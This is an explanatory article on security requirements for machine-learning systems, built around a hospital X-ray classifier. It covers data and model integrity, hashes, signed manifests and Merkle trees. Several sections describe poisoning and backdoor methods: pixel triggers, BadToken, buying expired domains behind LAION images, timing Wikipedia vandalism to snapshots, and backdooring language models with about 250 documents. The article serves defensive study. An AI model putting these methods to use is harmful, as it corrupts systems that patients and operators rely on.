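# Security requirements for machine-learning systems: data and model integrity, limits on who takes part in training, and monitored access

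## The parts of a machine-learning system, the parties to it and the attacks on it

A machine-learning system is a computer system that gets part of its behaviour from data rather than from rules someone has written. To produce a system that tells a healthy lung from an infected one, for example, a training program goes through thousands of labelled examples and adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels well enough. The weights and the architecture (the fixed arrangement of calculations that uses them) make up the model. Running the finished model on new inputs is called inference.

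Machine-learning systems have all the usual computer security problems, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. They also have some that arise only because their behaviour is learned from data. Someone who can change the training examples can change what the model does without changing any code, and an inspector cannot find the damage by reading the model, which is a very long list of numbers.

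A security requirement states a property that a system must or should have, ideally one that a test can confirm or refute. SPATIAL, a research project with European Union funding, published a set of these requirements for machine learning in November 2022. In *Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture*, Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) examined the main ways of training and running a model, identified who can access what in each, and derived eight new requirements. A hospital that builds a classifier for chest X-rays is a representative example.

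### From the X-ray machine to the doctor

Suppose the hospital wants a program that takes a chest X-ray and returns the probability of pneumonia. The data sources are the hospital's own X-ray machines, two partner clinics and a public research collection. Each clinic can read and change its own images and labels, but not anyone else's.

All of this goes to a storage server, whose administrators can read and change the whole dataset. Marchal and colleagues rate a malicious storage platform as more dangerous than a malicious source because an attacker who controls the platform can see all the data when choosing what to change.

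The next part is the training platform, the machines and software that run the training. Our hospital rents it from a cloud company, so the company (or an intruder in its systems) can read and change both the images and the weights. The platform also runs models and code from people who have no account at the hospital. Most teams download a pre-trained model from a model hub, a public site for models and datasets, and retrain it on their own images. They also use free libraries for training and for serialisation, which is packing data or a model into a file and unpacking it again. The people who maintain those libraries therefore have indirect access to the hospital's data and model.

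When training ends, the hospital copies the model to a deployment platform, the machines and software that answer queries. The platform's operator can read the weights, every patient's X-ray and every prediction, and can replace the model. The user, a doctor at a workstation, has the least access. She chooses which image to send and reads the resulting prediction.

In an early threat model for machine learning, *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) notes that an attacker who can read the training data can use it to mimic the model, while one who can change the data can corrupt the model itself. *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) lists four parties that may be untrustworthy: the cloud platform, the supplier of the model, the manufacturer of the hardware and the user. It counts 2⁴ − 1 = 15 situations in which at least one of them is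 untrusted. The manufacturer could build malicious circuits into the chip that runs the model. Even if the cloud company is trustworthy, another of its customers might intercept the traffic.

### Six architectures

The hospital above trains on one platform and answers queries from one server. Other arrangements spread the work over more machines, and each changes who can access what. The table follows the analysis by Marchal and colleagues and includes both forms of distributed training.

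| Architecture | Who holds the data | Who holds the model |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised training | Storage and training platform: all training data | Training platform |
| Distributed training, data parallel | Each worker node: its share of the training data | Parameter server and every worker node |
| Distributed training, model parallel | Nodes with the input layer: the training inputs; others: intermediate results | Each worker node: its part |
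| Federated learning | Each participant: its own training data | Parameter server and every participant |
| Central inference | Deployment platform: all queries and predictions; each user: their own | Deployment platform |
| Local inference | Each user's device: its own queries and predictions | Every user's device |
| Distributed inference, split by layer | First node: the query; last node: the prediction | Each worker node: its part |

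Centralised training is the simplest arrangement, and teams move away from it mostly when the data or the model is too large for one server. In data-parallel training, a coordinating machine called the parameter server sends the same starting weights to several worker nodes. Each node trains on its own chunk of the images and sends its weights back. The server averages them and sends out the average, and the cycle repeats until the model is good enough.

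Model-parallel training splits the model instead of the data. A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes the output of the layer before, and different worker nodes can hold different layers. Marchal and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of this. In one, every node has the entire training set, and in the other, most nodes have only intermediate results. The second account fits the mechanism better, at least where the model is split between layers, because a node that holds the fifth layer needs the output of the fourth but not the original input, such as an X-ray.

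Federated learning is data parallelism among parties who do not want to share data. If forty hospitals take part, the parameter server picks some of them at random and sends them the current model. Each trains it on its own patients' images and returns only the updated weights, so no image leaves its hospital. The server then combines the weights in a weighted sum. But every participant has a copy of the shared model and can send back whatever it likes.

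The inference architectures involve similar trade-offs. Central inference keeps the model on one server and lets users reach it only through a query interface, which protects the weights but sends every patient's image over the network. Local inference puts a copy on each clinic's own machine, so the images stay in the building, but anybody who controls the machine can take the model unless special hardware protects it. Distributed inference splits a model over several small devices because none of them has enough memory for all of it. If the model is split between layers, a device in the middle of the chain has neither the query nor the answer, but if the layers themselves are split, each device gets part of both. Marchal and colleagues conclude that no architecture is best for security overall, which seems right because each one reduces one party's access and increases another's.

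### The vocabulary

An asset is anything of value in the system. The hospital's assets are the images, the weights and the predictions. A vulnerability is a weakness, such as a storage account whose password six people share. A threat is the possibility that somebody uses a vulnerability to do harm, for instance that a technician with a grudge relabels scans. It becomes an attack if the technician does so. A control is a technical or organisational measure to prevent an attack, such as separate accounts, or to detect one, such as a check of every file before training. A requirement sets a goal and leaves the choice of controls open. For example, one requirement in the SPATIAL set is that training data keep its integrity between the sources and the training platform, and the hospital chooses how to achieve this.

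Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can read an asset. For a model, this must include what its predictions reveal, because an attacker may learn about the weights or the patients from them alone. Researchers on attacks against machine learning often class both kinds of leak as "privacy" problems. Availability means that the system gives usable answers when people need them.

In ordinary computing, integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the program without authorisation. That definition works well for files of images or weights, but Marchal and colleagues also apply the word to predictions, where it means that the model keeps performing as expected even under attack. A model can meet the first definition and fail the second, because an attacker can get a wrong prediction from the hospital's model without altering it.

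### Four attacks on the learning algorithm

Poisoning means changing training data or model updates so that the trained model misbehaves. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, and ordinary accuracy tests usually expose it. A backdoor is harder to find, since the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) creates a backdoor by adding a white square, three pixels by three, to the corner of some training images and changing their labels to the attacker's class. A trigger can also be a normal part of an image. *BadToken* (2025) used the "L" that commonly marks the left side on an X-ray to attack a language model that writes diagnoses from images, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time in a test with 50 images. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in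 *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, that a backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and later to the input that carries the trigger.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input, not the model itself, to make the model give a wrong answer. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Khalid and colleagues attacked a classifier of German traffic signs, assuming an attacker with access to the picture just after the camera takes it. They searched for the smallest disturbance that would change the answer, and made the classifier read a stop sign as a 60 km/h speed limit. In a hospital, the equivalent attacker would be someone on the network between the X-ray machine and the classifier. Some evasion attacks need less access. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that use stickers on a real road sign, or printed spectacle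 frames that fool face recognition. Researchers have studied evasion attacks on chest X-rays since at least 2018, and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) is a recent example.

Model extraction means reproducing a model, or part of it, from its answers to queries. A user sends inputs, records the answers, trains a substitute on these pairs, and uses the substitute to choose the most informative queries to send next. Marchal and colleagues cite a credit-risk model that was extracted with 1,150 ordinary queries within ten minutes, though complex models take far more queries. The copy has commercial value, and it also makes evasion easier because the attacker can study it in private for as long as necessary.

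Training-data inference means learning facts about the training data from a model, its updates or its outputs. Models tend to respond a little differently to examples from their training set, typically with more confidence, and an attacker who can measure the difference can tell whether a given person's record was in it. If a classifier was trained only on patients of a cancer clinic, this effectively reveals a person's cancer diagnosis. A related method takes a record with one field missing, tries the possible values and checks which one makes the model respond as it would to a training example. Both methods work best on overfitted models, which have memorised their training examples instead of learning the general pattern. The attacker is usually a user of the deployed model, but in federated learning it can also be the parameter server or another participant, during training.

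### The same damage by other routes

All four attacks use channels that a working system has to leave open, because it must accept training data and answer queries. A supply-chain attack goes through a component that the hospital gets from outside, and a platform attack goes through control of the machines themselves. Different routes may lead to the same damage but require different controls. A backdoor, for example, can get into the X-ray classifier through doctored images from a partner clinic, a training library with malicious code added, or an intruder on the training server who replaces the finished model. Screening the images would not catch the malicious code in the library.

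*BAPLe++* (2026) describes a supply-chain attack on medical models. Hospitals can adapt a large general medical model to their own task by training a prompt, a small add-on that steers the model without changing its weights. The attacker puts a backdoor in the prompt, and either sells prompt training as a service or posts the trained prompt on a public hub. A hospital that checks only the model's weights will therefore find nothing wrong.

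Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on platforms to traditional cybersecurity. This is sensible for a taxonomy of attacks on learning but would be a poor choice for security requirements, because an intruder with full control of the training server doesn't need a sophisticated poisoning method. Marchal and colleagues include platforms.

### Hashes, digital signatures and manifests

Several of the later requirements come down to a question about files: is this the same file that the other party sent? The standard tool is a hash, a short value computed from a file that changes, for practical purposes, whenever the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 hexadecimal digits. Suppose that the label of one X-ray sits in a file with a single character in it, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none. The hashes of the two versions begin like this:

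```
file contains 1    6b86b273ff34fce1...
file contains 0    5feceb66ffc86f38...
```

Changing one byte of a file, even a file of weights many gigabytes long, produces a hash with no visible resemblance to the original. The clinic computes the hash before it sends the file, and the hospital computes it again on arrival. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed on the way.

This catches accidental changes, but not an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash sent with it, because anyone can compute a hash. A digital signature can expose that substitution. The clinic has a private key and a matching public key, and it uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to this file and this clinic, but only the holder of the private key could have made it. The check is reliable only if the private key stays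 private and the hospital has the clinic's real public key, not one supplied by the attacker.

A dataset may have a hundred thousand files, so instead of signing each one, the clinic signs a manifest that lists every file with its hash. The hospital checks the signature on the manifest and then checks each file against its entry. It will notice altered, missing and extra files. Detecting extra files matters because an attacker can poison a dataset just by adding to it.

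A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since somebody computed the hash. If the technician relabelled the scans before the clinic made its manifest, every check will pass. This is why Vassilev and colleagues speak of protecting the integrity of datasets after they have been cleaned. Weights are harder to check because training usually involves chance. Two untampered runs on the same images tend to produce different weights, so the hospital has no correct hash to compare with that of a newly trained model.

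## How a threat model is turned into security requirements

Threat modelling means going through a system's design and working out what an attacker could do at each point. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learning components, divides it into five stages: understand the attackers, describe the system, look for threats in every part of it, rank the threats and design defences, and build and test the defences. Marchal and colleagues concentrate on finding the threats because they think general methods fall short at this stage. Those methods rely on the analyst to know how each component can go wrong. An analyst who doesn't know that a model retains information about its training data won't think to check whether the model leaks it.

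### From access to attacks

The SPATIAL analysis follows the same three steps for every architecture. The analyst records which party can read or change which asset, compares this record with a list of nine known vulnerabilities, and then judges how effective and how likely the resulting attacks are.

Four of the nine vulnerabilities are the attacks on learning: poisoning, evasion, model extraction and training-data inference. Three more are third-party components that somebody has tampered with: a machine-learning library, a serialisation library and a pre-trained model. The other two are an intruder controlling the training platform and an intruder controlling the deployment platform.

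The record of access can reveal threats that the list alone would miss. Marchal and colleagues list training-data inference as a danger of the inference phase only. The attacker needs a model to examine, but in federated learning the parameter server receives every hospital's updated weights, so it can run the attack during training. The analysis of federated learning therefore includes this threat.

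The judgements in the third step are expressed in words, not numbers. In centralised training, an outsider who can change labels through user feedback is a moderate threat, because feedback affects only a few labels. In model-parallel training, a single bad worker node can ruin the whole model, because every layer depends on the others. In data-parallel training, averaging usually dilutes a bad node's influence, unless an attacker designs the node's weights to override those of the other nodes. Marchal and colleagues consider a serious break-in at a central inference server unlikely if a trusted company runs it. For distributed inference, they call the threat of a compromised library "very high", because the nodes are typically independent devices with weak security and compromising one is enough.

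### From two requirements to eight more

The SPATIAL project began with two broad requirements that didn't specify what engineers should build. Models must be resilient against adversarial attacks (MOD.RQ.5), and they should not leak information about their training data (MOD.RQ.6).

The first refinement names the attacks that models MUST be resilient against: evasion (SEC.RQ.1), poisoning (SEC.RQ.2), model extraction (SEC.RQ.4) and training-data inference (SEC.RQ.6). This tells the engineer which attacks to try. But all four requirements still apply to the model itself, and *Security and Privacy* warns that many security properties cannot be ensured at that level, and that some may not be realistic at all.

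The second refinement moves from the model to the files, machines and people around it. Nobody knows how to make a model that resists all poisoning, but it is possible to determine whether an image has changed between the clinic and the training server. This step produces the eight requirements in the table. Marchal and colleagues publish only a priority with each requirement; the threats in the third column come from their analysis of the architectures.

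| Identifier | Requirement | Threat behind it | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC.RQ.9 | Training data keeps its integrity between the data sources and the training platform | The storage platform, or someone on the way, poisons the data | MUST |
| SEC.RQ.10 | The model keeps its integrity between the training platform and the inference platform | Someone alters or replaces the finished model | MUST |
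| SEC.RQ.11 | Training and inference involve only the required minimum of parties | Every party is a potential attacker | SHOULD |
| SEC.RQ.12 | The model is as isolated as possible from its clients, with monitoring of every interaction | Users attempt evasion, model extraction or training-data inference | SHOULD |
| SEC.RQ.13 | The training platform is "properly secured to prevent any compromise" | An intruder reads all the training data or puts a backdoor in the model | MUST |
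| SEC.RQ.14 | The deployment platform is secure in the same sense | An intruder copies the model, replaces it or falsifies its predictions | MUST |
| SEC.RQ.15 | The system's operator verifies the provenance and integrity of inputs from external parties | A party supplies poisoned data, a doctored model update or false intermediate results | SHOULD |
| SEC.RQ.16 | The operator does the same for external machine-learning and serialisation libraries | A library adds a backdoor, or alters data while unpacking it | SHOULD |

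By convention in technical standards, MUST allows no exceptions, while SHOULD allows them for a good reason. The SPATIAL document uses the two inconsistently. It states in its executive summary that the number of parties "must be limited" and access to the model "must be restricted and monitored", but its table lists both as SHOULD. The weaker wording is easier to defend for the number of parties than for monitoring, because a federated project among forty hospitals exists to bring forty parties together. A hospital would do better to split SEC.RQ.12 into two requirements, because it puts isolation and monitoring under a single SHOULD even though its own text uses "must" for monitoring.

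SEC.RQ.9 and SEC.RQ.15 also overlap. SEC.RQ.9 makes the integrity of training data a MUST, but SEC.RQ.15 uses SHOULD for external inputs, and Marchal and colleagues give training data as an example of these. The images from a partner clinic fall under both requirements, so the hospital should apply SEC.RQ.9, which is stricter.

The priorities also don't follow from the earlier judgements in any obvious way. The "very high" threat from libraries in distributed inference leads to a SHOULD, while the "unlikely" break-in at a central server leads to a MUST. The potential damage may explain this, since an intruder on the server controls everything there, but Marchal and colleagues give no rule for weighing damage against likelihood.

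### One requirement followed to its test

According to the record of access for the hospital's X-ray classifier, the storage server's administrators can change every clinic's images. The list of vulnerabilities includes a matching attack, poisoning by altering existing data. This is judged to be a bigger threat than a malicious clinic, which leads to SEC.RQ.9: the integrity of the data MUST be guaranteed between the sources and the training platform.

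SEC.RQ.9 isn't testable yet because "guaranteed" doesn't specify who checks the data, when they check it or what happens if the check fails. The hospital might rewrite it as "the training job refuses any file whose hash is not in a manifest signed by the data owner". This rule specifies an asset, a moment, a condition and a response. To test it, the tester can alter one byte of one image on the storage server and start the job, which must stop. The tester should also run the job on the unaltered images, because a job that always stops would pass the first test.

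It is worth trying other changes too, from the position of a malicious storage administrator who does not have the clinic's private key.

| What the tester does on the storage server | What happens under the rule |
|---|---|
| Alters one byte of an image | The job stops, because the new hash is not in the manifest |
| Adds an image | The job stops for the same reason |
| Alters an image and rewrites the manifest to match | The job stops, provided it accepts only the clinic's signature |
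| Deletes a hundred images of pneumonia | The job runs, because every remaining file has a valid hash |
| Puts back last year's dataset with last year's signed manifest | The job runs, because the signature is genuine |

The last two results are failures. Deleting carefully chosen images can damage a model as much as altering them, and an old dataset may contain mislabelled scans that the clinic has since corrected. So the hospital needs two more rules. The job must stop if any file in the manifest is missing, and it must accept only the manifest version specified by the person ordering the training. Building such manifests for large, changing datasets is a separate problem.

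Some poisoning will still get through. Scans relabelled before the clinic signed the manifest do not violate SEC.RQ.9, which covers data only on its way from the source to the training platform. A malicious serialisation library could also alter the images while unpacking them after the check, a threat that falls under SEC.RQ.16. Defending against a single attack often takes several requirements, each at a different place in the system.

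### Other places to start

Marchal and colleagues start from the parties involved, whereas STRIDE, a widely used method from Microsoft, starts from a diagram of the system. The analyst considers the system's parts and asks whether someone can pretend to be somebody else (spoofing), alter data (tampering), deny having done something (repudiation), read what they should not (information disclosure), block the service (denial of service) or gain extra rights (elevation of privilege).

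*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Jaal and Bahsi, 2025) applies STRIDE to a healthcare system. A phone app sends sensor readings of a patient's blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen to a medical institution, where a model helps the staff make decisions. Their diagram of the system contains 39 elements (people, programs, data stores and the connections between them), 14 of which belong to the machine-learning part. They found 18 threats to these 14 elements. Eight were attacks on learning, such as poisoning, and ten were conventional, such as replacing the model file through weak access control.

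The main advantage of the approach is that it finds both kinds of threat in one pass. For example, tampering with the connection that carries patient data to the model amounts to an evasion attack, eavesdropping on it reveals medical data, and flooding it with queries stops the service. Eavesdropping can also prepare for evasion, because an attacker can train a substitute model on the recorded queries and predictions.

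The list of threats depends heavily on where the analyst draws the trust boundaries, because STRIDE, as Jaal and Bahsi use it, ignores connections that stay within a boundary. They put model training and model tuning inside the same boundary and assume that the organisation's procedures protect the link between them. Their analysis therefore omits the threat of an employee swapping the model on that link. Four experts from their own professional networks reviewed the results and agreed that the threats were relevant, though one pointed out the lack of insider threats and another mentioned backdoors. This feedback is useful, but it is weak evidence that the list is complete. Jaal and Bahsi also assume that the institution develops its models in-house, so they leave threats from suppliers and cloud services to later work. They stop before ranking the 18 threats, choosing defences or turning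 the threats into requirements.

STRIDE-AI, an adaptation of STRIDE for machine learning, starts from the assets. For each one, the analyst asks what it is for and how it could fail to do that, a technique that safety engineers call failure mode and effects analysis. The analyst then assigns each failure to a STRIDE category. For example, the labels on the hospital's X-rays are meant to give the correct diagnosis, and they fail if somebody flips them. Even if each X-ray machine signed its images, the labels would not be protected, because a radiologist adds them later. An analyst who only asked whether the images were signed could easily overlook this.

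Jaal and Bahsi object that the procedure is complex for security staff who do not know safety engineering, and that it does not clearly link its threats to the system diagram. Both objections are fair, but a team can ask "how could this asset fail?" without adopting the whole procedure.

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is Microsoft's guidance for security reviews of machine-learning products. It tells reviewers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and the organisation that supplies it. Its questions include how a team would know if its data had been poisoned or tampered with, whether the team could trace a bad record to the moment it entered the dataset, and whether it could go back to an earlier model and retrain. It also describes eleven threats, most of them with possible defences and a severity rating.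 For example, it rates poisoning aimed at particular predictions "critical" and poisoning that only lowers the quality of the data "important".

In one of their examples, a company collects data on oil futures from a well-known website, and an attacker breaks into the site and changes the figures. The company receives exactly what the site published, so it could fully satisfy SEC.RQ.9 and still train on poisoned data. The questions about recovery also expose a gap in the SPATIAL list, since none of the eight requirements covers what to do after a successful attack. The hospital could add its own requirement, such as being able to remove any one clinic's images and retrain the classifier within a week, and test it with a yearly drill.

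### Requirements that no test can confirm

SEC.RQ.13 and SEC.RQ.14 require platforms to be "properly secured to prevent any compromise". No test can confirm this, because an attacker might still break in after the hospital's testers have failed. The vague wording matters because these two requirements are probably the most important of the eight. An intruder who controls the training platform can switch off the check on the manifest. The hospital has to replace them with narrower rules, for example that nobody can log in to the training server with a password alone. A tester can check that rule by trying to log in that way.

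The wording of SEC.RQ.11 and SEC.RQ.12 is less of a problem. "Required minimum" and "as isolated as possible" mean little until someone writes down what the system needs, but once the hospital has listed the necessary parties and the reason for each, a tester can compare the list with the existing accounts. The other four requirements concern files, messages and libraries, and the hospital can make them testable in much the same way as it did with the storage server.

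Marchal and colleagues deliberately leave out controls. They argue that existing controls only mitigate attacks and usually depend on the application, the model or the data, so they are too specific to recommend to everyone. This argument is reasonable for defences inside the model, such as training it on examples of evasion attacks, but much less convincing for digital signatures, which work the same way for X-rays as for pictures of traffic signs. General guidance on controls also already existed. Marchal and colleagues themselves describe a 2021 study by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that matched 37 controls to threats. Without an example of a control, a busy team may just write in its documentation that integrity is guaranteed.

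The verbal judgements are another weakness, since nobody can say how much worse "very high" is than "moderate". The usual remedy, which *Security and Privacy* also describes, is to score the likelihood and damage of each threat on a rough scale and rank the threats by the product. Suppose the hospital gives a malicious storage administrator 2 for likelihood and 9 for damage, which makes 18, and a careless clinic 5 and 3, which makes 15. If a colleague scores the administrator's likelihood as 1 instead, the product falls to 9 and the clinic ranks higher.

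*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) gives a more elaborate calculation. Each control gets two weights from 0 to 5, one for how much it contributes to a property such as confidentiality and one for how much it protects a particular asset. The assessor multiplies the two weights and divides the result by the total of these products for all controls, which gives the control's share. The asset's protection score is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by how well the organisation has implemented the control, from 0 to 1.

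In the worked example, two controls protect the confidentiality of one asset. The controls' products are 2 × 2 = 4 and 4 × 5 = 20, so their shares are 4/24 and 20/24, or about 0.17 and 0.83. If the organisation implements the first control fully and the second halfway, the score is 4/24 + 10/24 = 14/24, or about 0.58.

For another asset in the example, only one control applies, with a weight of 2 for confidentiality and 2 for the asset. Its share is therefore 1, and an organisation that implements it fully gets a perfect score, even though the assessors themselves consider the control mediocre. This is because the score measures how thoroughly the organisation has implemented the controls on its list, not whether the list is good enough. Numbers make it easier than words to see where two assessors disagree, but both come from the same kind of judgement.

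Despite these faults, the SPATIAL requirements are a good list to start from. As Marshall and colleagues observe, security engineers and data scientists typically have different skills, and a hospital may have nobody with both. Eight short requirements covering the data, the model, the libraries, the platforms and the users give the two groups something to discuss before the system is built, when changes are easier to make. Many of the threats are obvious, but *Security and Privacy* gives a good reason to write them down anyway, which is to make sure that somebody builds and tests the defences. A hospital could, for example, buy software that verifies signatures and never turn the verification on. Next to each requirement, the hospital should therefore list the parties it concerns, a rule specific enough to test, the test itself and the name of the person who runs it.

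## Keeping training data intact between its sources and the training platform

A training job that rejects any file not listed in a signed manifest is only as reliable as the manifest. The hospital has to decide who computes the first hash, and when. It also has to account for its own changes to the files, because it will shrink every X-ray before training, which changes the hash.

### From the X-ray machine to the training job

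The clinic should compute the first hash as soon as a file exists, which for an image is when the X-ray machine saves it. The label needs its own entry because a radiologist adds it later. If the clinic only hashes everything on its server once a year, a dishonest technician has up to a year to relabel scans without causing a hash mismatch.

The hospital checks the signature and the hashes when the data arrives and again when the training job starts. The first check catches changes made in transit, while the clinic probably still has the originals and can send them again. The second check catches changes made on the storage server, where the data may have sat for months. For this second check, the job should copy the files to the training machine first and check the copies. If it checks the files on the storage server and then reads them again for training, an administrator can swap them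 in between.

Between the two checks, the hospital changes the images on purpose. It shrinks them, converts them to another format and deletes the patients' names. Each step produces a file that matches nothing in the clinic's manifest, so the hospital needs a log that connects the new hash to the old one. An entry might look like this:

```
input      hash of the original image
output     hash of the smaller image
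program    resize.py, version 2.1, hash of the program file
settings   512 x 512 pixels
signed by  data engineer, 3 March
```

Anyone who doubts the entry can run the same program on the original image and compare the hashes. This works only if the program produces the same file every time. If it crops images at random, for instance, the log must also include the random seed.

*AI Data Security* (2025) recommends a similar system. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote this guidance with the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies want the original data signed, and each revision signed by the person who made it. A resized image that the organisation keeps should become a new entry in an append-only database, where entries can be added but not changed or removed. An administrator who alters an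 image then can't also change the record of its history. A hospital may have to delete a patient's images, so it can put only their hashes in the append-only database and keep the images in storage that allows deletion.

In SEC.RQ.15, Marchal and colleagues want the operator to verify the provenance of outside data, as well as its integrity, before using it. The clinic may have bought some of the images or downloaded them from a public site, so its signature proves only that it approved them. The hospital should therefore ask for a record of which machine took each image and who labelled it. The requirement also covers model updates from participants in federated learning, which need different checks because there is no original file to compare them with.

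### Merkle trees

The hashes of a hundred thousand images take up about 3 megabytes, so the hospital can store the whole manifest next to the data. LAION-5B, a public collection of five billion image addresses with captions, would need 160 gigabytes for the hashes alone. A worker node that trains on a small chunk of such a dataset would have to fetch the entire list to check its signature.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The data owner hashes every file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until only one hash remains. This last hash is the root, and it is the only one that the owner has to sign. With eight files, the tree looks like this, where h12 is the hash of h1 followed by h2:

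```
                     root
             /                 \
         h1234                 h5678
        /     \               /     \
     h12       h34         h56       h78
    /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Suppose a worker node has received file 3 and the signed root, and wants to know whether the file belongs to the dataset. It needs three more hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. It then does the following:

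1. It hashes file 3, which gives h3.
2. It hashes h3 followed by h4, which gives h34.
3. It hashes h12 followed by h34, which gives h1234.
4. It hashes h1234 followed by h5678 and compares the result with the signed root.

If somebody alters file 3, h3 changes, and so does every hash above it. The node doesn't need to trust whoever supplies the three extra hashes. A malicious storage administrator would have to find false values that still produce the right root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that with SHA-256.

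Doubling the number of files adds only one hash to the proof. A hundred thousand files need 17 hashes, and five billion need 33, which is about one kilobyte. Updates also take little computation. When a radiologist corrects file 3, the owner recomputes only h3, h34, h1234 and the root, and signs the new root.

A real implementation also marks the hashes of files differently from the hashes of pairs, so that an attacker can't pass off h1 followed by h2 as a file. A proof for file 3 doesn't show whether file 5 is missing. To find missing files, the hospital has to rebuild the whole tree or keep a list of which file numbers each node should receive.

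### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

Many public image datasets contain only web addresses and captions. Publishers leave out the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so anyone who wants to train on a dataset downloads them from the original websites. This may be months or years after the publisher collected them, and whoever controls a website can change its images in the meantime. That may no longer be the original owner, because people rent domain names for a limited period. When someone stops paying, anybody else can take over the name and every image address under it.

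In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues worked out what this would cost an attacker. They looked up every domain in ten datasets, found which had expired and checked which of those were for sale. The table gives some of their results.

| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
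|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to be easier targets, but new ones are also vulnerable. Some domains in COYO-700M had already expired and were for sale on the day it was released, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year. For $60, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

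The attacker cannot change the captions, which are in the published list, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether controlling the images was enough. They chose suitable captions whose images were on domains that cost $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model put a chosen picture in the class they wanted 60% of the time. In a second experiment, they got a safety filter to flag a chosen image as obscene more than 90% of the time.

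To check whether anyone still downloaded the old lists, they also bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered all requests with an error message and counted the visitors who were clearly working through a list. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads over six months. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. The one suspicious domain among the larger ones in CC3M belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement.

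As an obvious defence, the publisher can add a SHA-256 hash of each image to the list, and the downloader can discard every image that doesn't match. This stops the attack completely, but it can also discard most of the dataset. Of the 3.3 million original images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched. Websites often re-encode, crop and resize their pictures, so a strict downloader would throw away 62% of the available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

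A perceptual hash, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the images. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes. However, an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so Carlini and colleagues do not consider this a real defence. It is simpler for a hospital that uses a public collection to download the images once, examine and hash them, and then train only on its own copy.

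Publishers have partly fixed the problem. When Carlini and colleagues started, only PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes of their images, and most of the popular programs for downloading them ignored the hashes. After the researchers' warning, six of the other eight datasets added SHA-256 hashes: CC3M, CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had recorded, but users have to turn it on. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes. Nobody had saved the original image files of LAION-400M, so its hashes presumably come from a later copy, and any image that had changed by then would still pass the check.

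### Poison that is older than the first hash

Any data that was already bad at the source passes every check, as in the cases of LAION-400M and the technician's relabelled scans. Marchal and colleagues claim only that SEC.RQ.9 "reduces the chance" of poisoning.

Wikipedia, for example, publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month instead of letting crawlers copy the live site. The copying program goes through the articles in a fixed order, and Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker could vandalise the article just before then. A volunteer would probably undo the edit soon afterwards, but the published copy would contain it permanently and still have a valid hash. The researchers made no edits themselves but estimated from the editing history that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles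 if Wikipedia didn't block the account first.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, or hold each copy back for a day and apply volunteers' corrections before publishing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the time for corrections from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%, though most of the web has no volunteers to make such corrections.

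Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1%. For a large language model, that would be an enormous amount of text, so large models seemed fairly safe. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), using about 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, which is a standard ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the clean ones and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

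Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack aimed to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant that the text had clearly degraded. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise was more than 200 at every model size.

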